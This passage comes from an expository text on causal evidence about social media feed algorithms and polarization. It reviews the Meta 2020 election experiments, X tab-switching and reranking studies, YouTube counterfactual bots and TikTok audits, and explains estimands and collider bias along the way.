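| Fewer like-minded posts | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The chronological feed hardly changed the political mix of posts, presumably because people still had the same friends and followed the same Pages, so it is a weak test of whether like-minded content polarizes people. Even in the third trial, much of what replaced the like-minded posts came from sources on neither side. Participants also became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts that remained.

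None of the three trials found a statistically significant effect on affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the opposing one) or on how closely people's opinions on issues followed party lines.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight main outcomes. That is 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth, 0.056 (range 0.001 to 0.111), suggested that people who saw fewer like-minded posts became slightly more partisan in their votes and their views of the candidates, but it was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes tested.

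The other two trials had samples of about the same size. If 23,000 people are split into two equal groups, a simple comparison has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.026 standard deviations. Weighting the participants to resemble Facebook users in general widens that margin, and controlling for their earlier answers narrows it. Trials of this size can therefore miss a small shift in average attitudes but should generally detect a large one.

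### Leaving Facebook, or only its political ads

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to stay off the platforms entirely. Their main samples contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off for the six weeks before the election. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first of those weeks, so the groups differed for five weeks.

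The $150 offer cut daily use by about 83%. Allcott and colleagues used the random offer as an instrument for staying away, so their estimates apply to people who stayed away because of the money. The 95% confidence intervals for the effects of staying away were as follows.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization (standard deviations) | −0.062 to 0.000 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
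| Issue polarization (standard deviations) | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Political knowledge (standard deviations) | −0.069 to 0.003 | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Favorability of Donald Trump (standard deviations) | −0.030 to 0.005 | −0.014 to 0.021 |
| Turnout (percentage points) | within about ±1.6 | within about ±1.6 |
| Vote (1 for Trump, −1 for Biden, 0 otherwise) | −0.046 to −0.005 | −0.012 to 0.034 |

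The effect of leaving Facebook on people's votes looks statistically significant, but it narrowly missed the stricter threshold the researchers had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. The estimate of −0.026 is equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. Allcott and colleagues are cautious about this result, partly because people's opinions of Trump moved less than such a change in votes would imply.

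They describe the effects on polarization as precisely estimated and close to zero, which is fair by the usual standards of survey research. But they also cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. On that scale, the interval for Facebook ranges from no effect to a drop that would reverse about three years of growth in five weeks.

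People who left Facebook did change in other ways. They became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, and took part less in politics, with most of the drop online. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports that leaving Facebook also improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The estimate for Instagram was 0.041, which was not significant after adjustment for the number of outcomes.

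Leaving Facebook removes friends, groups and ads as well as the algorithm, and people fill the time with something else. Participants spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, roughly a quarter of the time the comparison group spent on Facebook's app. The result is therefore the effect of replacing Facebook with a mix of other activities, including apps with their own algorithms.

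The project's newest experiment, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), removed much less than the others. For the six weeks before the election, the researchers replaced all political ads with other ads for some of the 36,906 people in the Facebook sample and 25,925 in the Instagram sample. The confidence intervals rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on knowledge, both kinds of polarization, participation and the perceived legitimacy of the election.

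The ads resemble the content in the first section's invented feed, which matched people's views without changing them. Democratic ads went mainly to Democrats and Republican ads mainly to Republicans, and the strongest partisans saw the most. Comparing the ads people saw with their opinions would have shown a strong association, although removing the ads had no detectable effect on opinions. Many of the ads weren't meant to change minds. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% asked for donations and 26% were meant to persuade.

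### What removing the algorithm can show

In the notation used for the voting experiment, the chronological trial estimates the average over participants of

Yᵢ(Ian has the chronological feed, nearly everyone else has the algorithm) − Yᵢ(nearly everyone, including Ian, has the algorithm)

in late 2020, after years of Facebook use. Random assignment identifies this quantity, provided that dropping out doesn't make the groups differ, but it leaves several other questions open:

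- The trial doesn't estimate what the algorithm did to people in the years before it began.
- It doesn't estimate what would happen if everyone lost the algorithm. Participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected what they saw and passed on, and news outlets still had reason to write for the algorithm.
- It doesn't separate the order of the posts from the amount of time people spent reading them, because the chronological feed changed both.
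- It doesn't show what more algorithmic selection would do. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons, and warn that the two might not have opposite effects of equal size.
- It doesn't cover people who declined to take part, other countries or quieter times. Weights can correct for recorded differences such as party and education, but not for an unrecorded trait that makes someone both willing to join a study and unusually hard to persuade.

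The first of these gaps may matter most. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* compares such trials to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would lose hardly any of their fluency, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. If a feed algorithm had raised polarization by 0.3 standard deviations over ten years, and 5% of that increase wore off in three months without it, the drop would be 0.015 standard deviations, too small for any of these experiments to detect reliably.

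Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure such cumulative effects. They found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but this is weak evidence against cumulative effects, because opinions formed in one year on the site may fade as slowly as those formed in ten. Gentzkow, one of the leaders of the deactivation study, says in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that the team has not ruled out a contribution to polarization over time. A later experiment on X found that starting to use an algorithm can also have a different effect from stopping, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026).

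A more general objection is that polarization is a property of a whole society, whose parts react to one another. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* argues that trials of scattered individuals can't rule out society-wide effects, and that interpretations of the Meta experiments often overlooked this. The objection limits what we can conclude from the null results about democracy as a whole. But the results are still evidence against a more modest claim, that the usual feed was sustaining individual users' attitudes from week to week. If it had been, changing the feed for three months should have changed those attitudes.

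### A control group whose feed changed

The chronological trial also had a problem with its comparison group, which led to a public dispute in September 2024. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election. These changes, which the company called "break-glass" measures, were meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned them. According to University College Dublin's *New eLetter in Science questions Meta-funded study* (2024), the changes began around the start of November 2020, and the algorithm returned to its earlier behavior in March 2021.

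The comparison group had the algorithmic feed, so these changes affected what its members saw. If the changes began on November 3, Guess and colleagues spent 51 of the trial's 91 days comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy sources' share of content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that Meta's emergency changes to the algorithm around the election may explain a considerable part of that difference. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial. The 40.9% figure may therefore not show how well the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

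A rough calculation suggests how large that part might be. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the trial, it would have contained about 78 without them (59/0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. If the cut applied for only 51 of the 91 days, the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32% fewer than the chronological feed without the changes. To account for the entire difference, the changes would have had to remove an average of 41% of untrustworthy content over the whole trial.

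These figures are only illustrative, because the two teams measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy. The 24% is also a change over time across Facebook, and the news changed after the election. Bagchi and colleagues think a surge of false claims may have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect, in which case the true reduction was larger. The abstract of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* says the measures reduced misinformation in the study's control group. That is likely, but the letter's data don't separate that group from other users.

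The measures may also have started to work earlier. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the US 2020 Election* (2024), a paper from the Meta project, tracked how widely posts spread. According to Iyer's summary, views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election, and the researchers attributed this partly to the emergency measures. If so, the comparison group had an ordinary feed for only about the first month.

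The researchers who ran the chronological study replied that the emergency changes affect how far their results generalize, not whether they are valid. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) treats the changes the same way. The researchers are right about the comparison they made. The study assigned feeds at random, so the differences between the groups came from the feeds, whatever Meta was doing to the algorithm at the time.

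But the paper's title is a question about how "social media feed algorithms" affect people, and few readers would take that to mean an algorithm under emergency rules. So Bagchi and colleagues are right that the paper left out something readers needed to know. The journal's editors seem to have agreed at least in part. They wrote in an editorial published alongside the letter that the measures might have affected the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

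The dispute matters more for the finding about misinformation than for the finding about attitudes. Among people with the usual feed in Nyhan and colleagues' trial, sources that repeatedly posted misinformation accounted for 0.76% of what they saw. Even if the normal algorithm would have shown them a third more content from these sources, that would have added about one item in 400, which is unlikely to change average polarization much. However, a small minority of users sees far more misinformation, and the emergency changes may also have reduced other kinds of inflammatory content. Nobody can check this because Meta has not published the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

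This criticism applies less to the other trials. In the trials that removed reshares or like-minded posts, both groups still had Facebook's algorithm, so the emergency changes presumably affected both. Those changes could still have made the usual feed less polarizing, leaving less for the intervention to improve. The deactivation period ended the day after the election, before most of the emergency period.

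Bagchi and colleagues also point out that platforms, unlike the researchers in these trials, don't register their plans in advance when they change their algorithms. A company that knows what a study will measure could therefore make its algorithm look better while the study runs. They don't say that Meta did this in 2020, when the company had an obvious reason of its own to act against false claims about the election.

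Researchers can partly guard against this by recording every change to the ranking system and reporting results separately for the periods before and after each one. They could also keep a group of users on a frozen version of the algorithm, though in November 2020 that would have meant deliberately showing people more false claims about voter fraud. Both remedies, like the trial itself, need the company's cooperation. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a *Science* article in which Jenny Allen and Tucker, one of the project's two academic leaders, made this point about experiments on platforms. Because companies rarely agree to take part, they were interested in a newer kind of experiment that changes people's feeds without asking the platform.

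## Two experiments on X run without the company

In 2023 the social media site X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two tabs. The "For you" tab showed posts selected by X's algorithm, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The "Following" tab showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Researchers could therefore run an experiment on the algorithm without asking X if they could get people to stay on one tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users to do so in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

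The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They answered a survey in July 2023, and YouGov's software randomly assigned each of them to one of the tabs. They earned $2.50 for staying on that tab and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people answered both surveys.

### On and off

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic tab, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment assigned tabs regardless of which one people had been using, so about half of each group had to switch. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological tab, and the effect of turning it off for people who started on the algorithmic tab. Meta's chronological trial had measured the second effect.

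| | Started chronological, stayed (626 people) | Started chronological, switched (580) | Started algorithmic, stayed (1,918) | Started algorithmic, switched (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
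| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (p = 0.023). It made them 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (p = 0.022), and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (p = 0.009). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

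Switching the algorithm off moved none of the three opinions by more than about a point. The index also moved in the conservative direction, but only by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the range of chance.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. The estimates were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off.

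These are intention-to-treat effects. About 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned tab always or most of the time. Some installed a browser extension that recorded which tab they were using, and 89% of them were on their assigned tab. The estimated effects on participants who complied were similar.

### What the algorithm showed people

The same extension saved the first 100 posts a participant would see on each tab. Gauthier and colleagues then used a language model to label each post's political leaning and the kind of account it came from.

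| Share of posts | Chronological tab | Algorithmic tab |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favored popular posts. Those it showed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for posts on the chronological tab. It also favored conservative posts, but only by two or three in every hundred. The algorithm cut posts from news organizations by about five times as much. Opinions may have shifted because people saw less news, because they saw more conservative activists, or because they spent more time on X. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since changing tabs changed all three at once.

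The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds, but only from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents. Yet the shift in opinion came almost entirely from the second group. The sample is too small to establish this difference reliably, but it suggests that we can't infer how much a feed persuades people from how much it changes what they see.

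### Ties that the algorithm creates

Switching the algorithm on also changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological tab, those who switched were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account than those who stayed (p = 0.025). The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative political activists. Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets, and switching it off had no significant effect on any kind of following.

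This could explain why switching off the algorithm had so little effect. Someone who has used the algorithmic tab for years may already follow the activists it recommended, and those activists' posts will keep appearing on the chronological tab.

To check this, the researchers compared the chronological tabs of people who had spent the experiment on the algorithmic tab with those of people who had stayed on the chronological tab throughout. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the first group (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Since the chronological tab shows only followed accounts, the difference must come from whom people followed. The two groups did not differ in this way at the time of the first survey.

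Only 270 of the people who switched the algorithm on shared their account names, so 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. New follows are unlikely to account for the whole effect on opinion, because more people seem to have changed their minds about Trump or Zelensky than began following conservatives. People on the algorithmic tab also saw its selections whether or not they followed anyone new. New follows better explain why an effect might last after someone leaves that tab, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study has no evidence of this happening to the same person.

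Even so, the finding complicates the account of homophily in earlier sections, where ties came from what people were already like. Here a tie can also come from the recommender:

assigned tab → activists' posts → accounts followed → more of their posts → opinion

accounts followed ← political leaning → opinion

A researcher who studies these users later will find conservatives following conservative activists, which looks like ordinary homophily. She may then compare only users who follow similar accounts, hoping to remove the influence of their earlier leanings. But that comparison also removes any effect the algorithm had through those accounts.

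It can do worse than that, because the accounts a person follows are a collider, affected by both the assigned tab and the person's leaning. A hypothetical experiment randomly divides 2,000 users between the two tabs, and half of the users on each tab lean right. If they followed no activists, 60% of right-leaning users and 20% of the others would hold a certain belief. Following conservative activists raises either figure by 10 percentage points. On the chronological tab, 20% of right-leaning users and none of the others follow them. On the algorithmic tab, 40% of right-leaning users and 20% of the others do.

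| | Chronological tab | Algorithmic tab |
|---|---|---|
| Follow conservative activists | 70 of 100 hold the belief (70%) | 170 of 300 (57%) |
| Don't follow them | 340 of 900 (38%) | 260 of 700 (37%) |
| All users | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 430 of 1,000 (43%) |

The algorithm raises belief by 2 points, as the bottom row shows. But in each of the other rows, belief is lower on the algorithmic tab. On the chronological tab, everyone who follows the activists leans right. The algorithm leads some other users to follow them too, and these users are still less likely to hold the belief than right-leaning followers. Adjusting for follows therefore makes the algorithm appear to reduce belief when it actually raises it.

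Adjusting for the accounts people followed before the experiment would be safe, as adjusting for leaning was in the first section's invented feed. But for long-time users outside an experiment, there may be no record from before the algorithm affected them.

### Testing the asymmetry

As with Fowler and Christakis's comparison of friends, a significant effect and an insignificant one don't by themselves show that the two effects differ. Gauthier and colleagues did test whether the two effects were equal and opposite, but the article reports the results only in its supplement.

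We can do a rough version of the test with the published estimates. If switching off undid switching on, the two effects on the overall index would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141, with a standard error of about 0.049 and a p-value of about 0.004, so the asymmetry in the index is unlikely to be due to chance. For the question about Trump alone, the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.1, so that asymmetry could easily be due to chance.

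But the two effects were measured in different groups of people. The researchers chose at random who switched, but participants had chosen their own starting tabs. Those who started on the chronological tab were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% versus 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% versus 68%). Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which tab people choose and how they react to its content.

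Suppose the algorithm can sway only the sort of person who chooses the chronological tab. Switching it on would sway these people by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off would have no effect on everyone else, because it had never swayed them. This would produce the observed asymmetry without any lasting effect. The average effect of the algorithm across all participants would then be 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.03 standard deviations. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch a random half of them back.

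The table of the four groups gives some support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks on the algorithmic tab, people who had switched from the chronological tab gave much the same answers as people who had used the algorithm all along. Only the 626 people who stayed on the chronological tab gave noticeably different answers.

The effect of switching on therefore also depends on a comparison with one fairly small group, 626 people who might by chance have been more liberal on these issues from the start. The first survey can't settle this, because it asked about partisanship and feelings toward the parties but not about policy priorities, the Trump investigations or Ukraine. But controlling for party and the other recorded characteristics made little difference, and random assignment makes a large initial gap unlikely.

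The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Several p-values are near 0.02, and the researchers' budget determined the sample size. With only about 1,200 people in this part of the experiment, the estimated effect on the index had to be at least 0.085 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is smaller than that, any significant estimate will exaggerate it.

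Outside experts mostly praised the design. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra said the idea of a persistent effect was probably the study's most significant contribution, but she raised the problem of unobserved traits. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

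The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the effects seem to occur through increased engagement and amplification "rather than through direct ideological persuasion". An algorithm designed to hold attention may well promote conservative posts only because they hold attention. This matters for judging X's intentions, but the algorithm influenced people either way, since the tab they were on changed their opinions.

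The algorithm has changed since 2023. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that, in a study of 715 American users, X was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with their values. One of the study's authors suggested that the algorithm gives replies a lot of weight, and people reply to posts that anger them. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in August 2026 that a recent adjustment had greatly reduced the problem. Unlike the invented feed in the first section, feeds like these don't simply match people with their own side. If a feed often shows people what they oppose, a correlation between content and belief could hide persuasion instead of exaggerating it.

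### Reranking one kind of post

An experiment that pays people to change tabs can test only the feeds that X offers. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues created their own feeds, again without X's involvement. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmic feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed the posts in a new order.

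The researchers wanted to know whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the procedure:

1. A language model identified the political posts in a participant's feed and checked each for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile.
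2. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group.
3. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. The researchers took these posts from other participants' feeds.
4. Each experiment had a control group whose members used the same extension but kept X's original order.

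The study took place in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and lasted ten days for each participant. For the first three days the extension changed nothing, so the researchers could record how people normally used X and how they felt. During those days, hostile posts made up about 11% of the average feed. Over the next seven days, the first treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw 23% more.

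Participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The published paper reports shifts of about two degrees in the expected directions, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. According to the preprint, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79).

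Either result alone would be weak evidence, since both intervals come close to zero. But the two experiments used different people and moved them in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. The treatment effects differ by about 4.6 degrees, with a standard error of about 1.5, and a difference that large would be unlikely if hostile posts had no effect. Short questions that the extension placed in the feed gave similar results, with answers 3.2 degrees warmer in one experiment and 2.6 degrees cooler in the other.

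A 23% increase in hostile posts apparently had as large an effect as a 91% reduction, which is odd. If the effect were proportional to the change, the increase would have cooled people's feelings by only about half a degree. The confidence interval includes that figure, so the similarity may be due to chance. The two changes also weren't exact opposites, because the added posts always agreed with the participant and had originally appeared in someone else's feed.

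We don't know how long the effect lasts. Participants answered the final survey the day after the intervention ended. By then the extension no longer had a detectable effect on how angry or sad they said they had felt while using social media, although it had shifted their answers within the feed by about 4 or 5 points on a 100-point scale.

One strength of the method is that participants could hardly tell what had changed, so they were unlikely to adjust their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed changes the researchers hadn't made. In the experiment with the two tabs, by contrast, everyone knew which tab they were on.

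### A whole system or a single ingredient

The two experiments seem to disagree about affective polarization, since reranking changed people's feelings toward the other party and switching tabs had no detectable effect on affective polarization. But they have different estimands. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the average of

Yᵢ(algorithmic tab) − Yᵢ(chronological tab)

separately for people who started on each tab. The experiment on reduced exposure by Piccardi and colleagues instead estimates the average of

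Yᵢ(algorithmic tab with few hostile posts) − Yᵢ(algorithmic tab as X delivers it)

The first experiment compares two complete ranking systems, which differ in their mix of news, entertainment, politics and posts from strangers. The second changes one kind of post, hostile posts, and leaves most of the system alone. Hostile posts could therefore polarize people even if X's algorithm as a whole did not. This could happen, for example, if the algorithm showed only slightly more of them than the chronological tab did.

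*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, an earlier experiment on Twitter, found that the algorithm amplified posts hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed. How much this would polarize people depends on the size of the increase. If hostile posts make up 8% of the chronological tab and 10.6% of the algorithmic one, the algorithm adds 2.6 percentage points. Cutting hostile posts by 91%, which warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees, would have removed about 9.7 points. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, adding 2.6 points would cool people's feelings by about 0.6 degrees, or about 0.02 standard deviations if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The margin of error for switching the algorithm on was nearly twice as large, so the experiment with tabs could easily have missed such an effect.

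The two designs also suit different decisions. A regulator who wants to know what X's algorithm did to its users in 2023 needs the comparison of tabs. An engineer deciding whether to demote hostile posts needs the reranking experiment, because comparing whole feeds doesn't show which posts matter.

### Six months on three platforms

A much longer experiment has since used the same technique. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five ways of changing feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity. A second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics. The remaining two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or that a language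 model predicted would appeal to both sides.

Together, the five changes reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations among 9,386 users (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Adding news had the largest estimated effect, a reduction of 0.044 standard deviations. But according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the data can't show which of the five worked best.

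This makes it more plausible that reranking can have an effect that lasts as long as the new ranking stays in place. However, the weekly questions that the extension placed in people's feeds showed no effect, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

The result is also compatible with the null results from Meta's trials, which could have missed an effect this small. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that Meta's trials changed the wrong things, and both explanations could be true.

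The browser extensions didn't change what participants saw in the platforms' phone apps, as the platforms themselves could have. The experiments therefore probably underestimate the effect the same ranking would have if it applied there too. Like Meta's trials, they left what other people posted unchanged.

Outside researchers also can't see the posts that a platform considered but didn't select, so Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow hostile posts from other participants' feeds. An extension can rearrange what a recommender has already chosen, but it can't record how likely the recommender was to show that person any other post.

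## YouTube: separating what viewers want from what the recommender adds

YouTube's chief product officer has said that 70% of the videos people watch there reach them through its recommendations, according to *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026). But people might have watched some of those videos without the recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon shopper who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. She may have needed a hat anyway and would have searched for one. Similarly, when someone clicks on one recommended partisan video after another, the recommender may have made her want them, or only made it easier to find videos she already wanted.

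Records of what real people watched don't show where the recommendations alone would have led them. Automated accounts that simulate users, often called sock puppets, can show this, but they have no preferences to compare with the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined viewing records with automated accounts.

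### Bots that copy a viewer

Their data came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. From people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, the researchers took stretches of 120 videos in a row. In early 2023 they used each chosen stretch as follows:

1. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with a cleared history, watched the first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same viewing record for all four.
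2. One of them, the control bot, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three chose their next 60 by a fixed rule. One always took the top video in the sidebar ("up next"), one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers scored each video by its channel's political leaning, with higher scores for channels further to the right. They then subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the control bot's.

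They call this difference the user's preference. If it is positive, the person watched more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

The experiment used 125 stretches of viewing: 32 that were almost entirely centrist and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Those heavy viewers account for only about 1% of all stretches, so the researchers oversampled them and then weighted the results.

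| Rule the bot followed | Gap between person and bot (95% confidence interval) | Gap in standard deviations of video scores |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 (0.027 to 0.032) | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 (0.013 to 0.019) | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 (0.045 to 0.050) | 0.59 |

These figures are regression estimates that account for how many centrist, right-wing and far-right videos the person had watched. All three are positive, and the gap was wider for people who had watched more far-right videos. For centrists it was small, with an effect size below 0.2 in the paper's 2023 preprint. The bots' videos didn't become more extreme as the bots followed more recommendations. An additional experiment with mostly far-left viewers gave similar results.

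A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when a viewer's tastes do. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a heavy far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's history. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked like any centrist's, whether the bot had started with 30 or 120 videos. The homepage's average score also became neutral after about 30 centrist videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly for bots that had started with 120.

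### What the gap leaves out

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The experiment is good evidence against the popular fear that YouTube leads passive viewers toward extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019, but it is weaker evidence about people who choose their own videos.

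In the abstract, the missing comparison is what a user would have viewed without recommendations. The rule-following bots instead show what she would have viewed if she had followed only recommendations. The control bot doesn't provide the missing comparison either, because it copies a person who used YouTube with its recommendations and presumably clicked on some of them. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped her tastes, much as X's algorithm led some people to follow new accounts.

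Suppose a sidebar lists 30 videos, three of them far-right. A viewer who likes such videos picks one 60% of the time, but without the sidebar she would have searched for one only 40% of the time, so the sidebar raises her far-right viewing by 20 points. A bot that picks at random chooses a far-right video 10% of the time. The method attributes the 50-point gap between her and the bot to her preference, which makes the sidebar seem to moderate what she watches.

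Even a recommender that picked videos at random from all of YouTube would seem moderate compared with an extreme viewer's own choices. This helps explain why the result is compatible with *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit that found ideological biases in YouTube's recommendations to sock puppet accounts, with some of these biases stronger for right-leaning accounts. Recommendations for a right-leaning viewer can be further right than what other people get and still be less partisan than what she would pick herself.

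The bots copied only what people did on YouTube, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Google can also track people on many news sites. To test whether this tracking affects recommendations, Chouaki and colleagues had sock puppets visit news articles that fact-checkers had labeled as misinformation. YouTube's recommendations then became slightly more similar to known false claims when the sock puppets used Chrome, but not when they used Brave, a browser that blocks trackers. The result is preliminary, and the increase was only 0.0134 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. If the result is confirmed, a bot with a copied YouTube history may still get different recommendations than the person it copies.

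### Simulated users on TikTok

On TikTok, an algorithm picks almost everything in the main "For You" feed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long runs with new accounts between April and November 2024. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, then watched what the feed showed them. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic accounts also saw attacks on their own party more often than Republican accounts (14.2% versus 5.8%).

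All the accounts followed the same script, so their own behavior can't explain the difference, but other people's behavior might. A recommender predicts what an account will like partly from what similar users liked. If real Republicans keep to their own side's videos more than real Democrats do, a bot that resembles a Republican will get a more one-sided feed. The training videos also differed, since eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments and other public engagement measures couldn't account for the skew, but they had no access to TikTok's private data.

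*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) later found a different pattern. It used a language model to decide which videos each of 68 accounts would watch and like. The accounts also watched cooking videos whenever these appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts trained on US politics got 5,117 political videos, while the eight trained on climate change got six climate videos. Political feeds mostly matched the side the account had been trained on and didn't become more one-sided over time. Four further accounts watched both sides equally and got mostly left-leaning videos, but four is a very small sample, and the news had changed since 2024.

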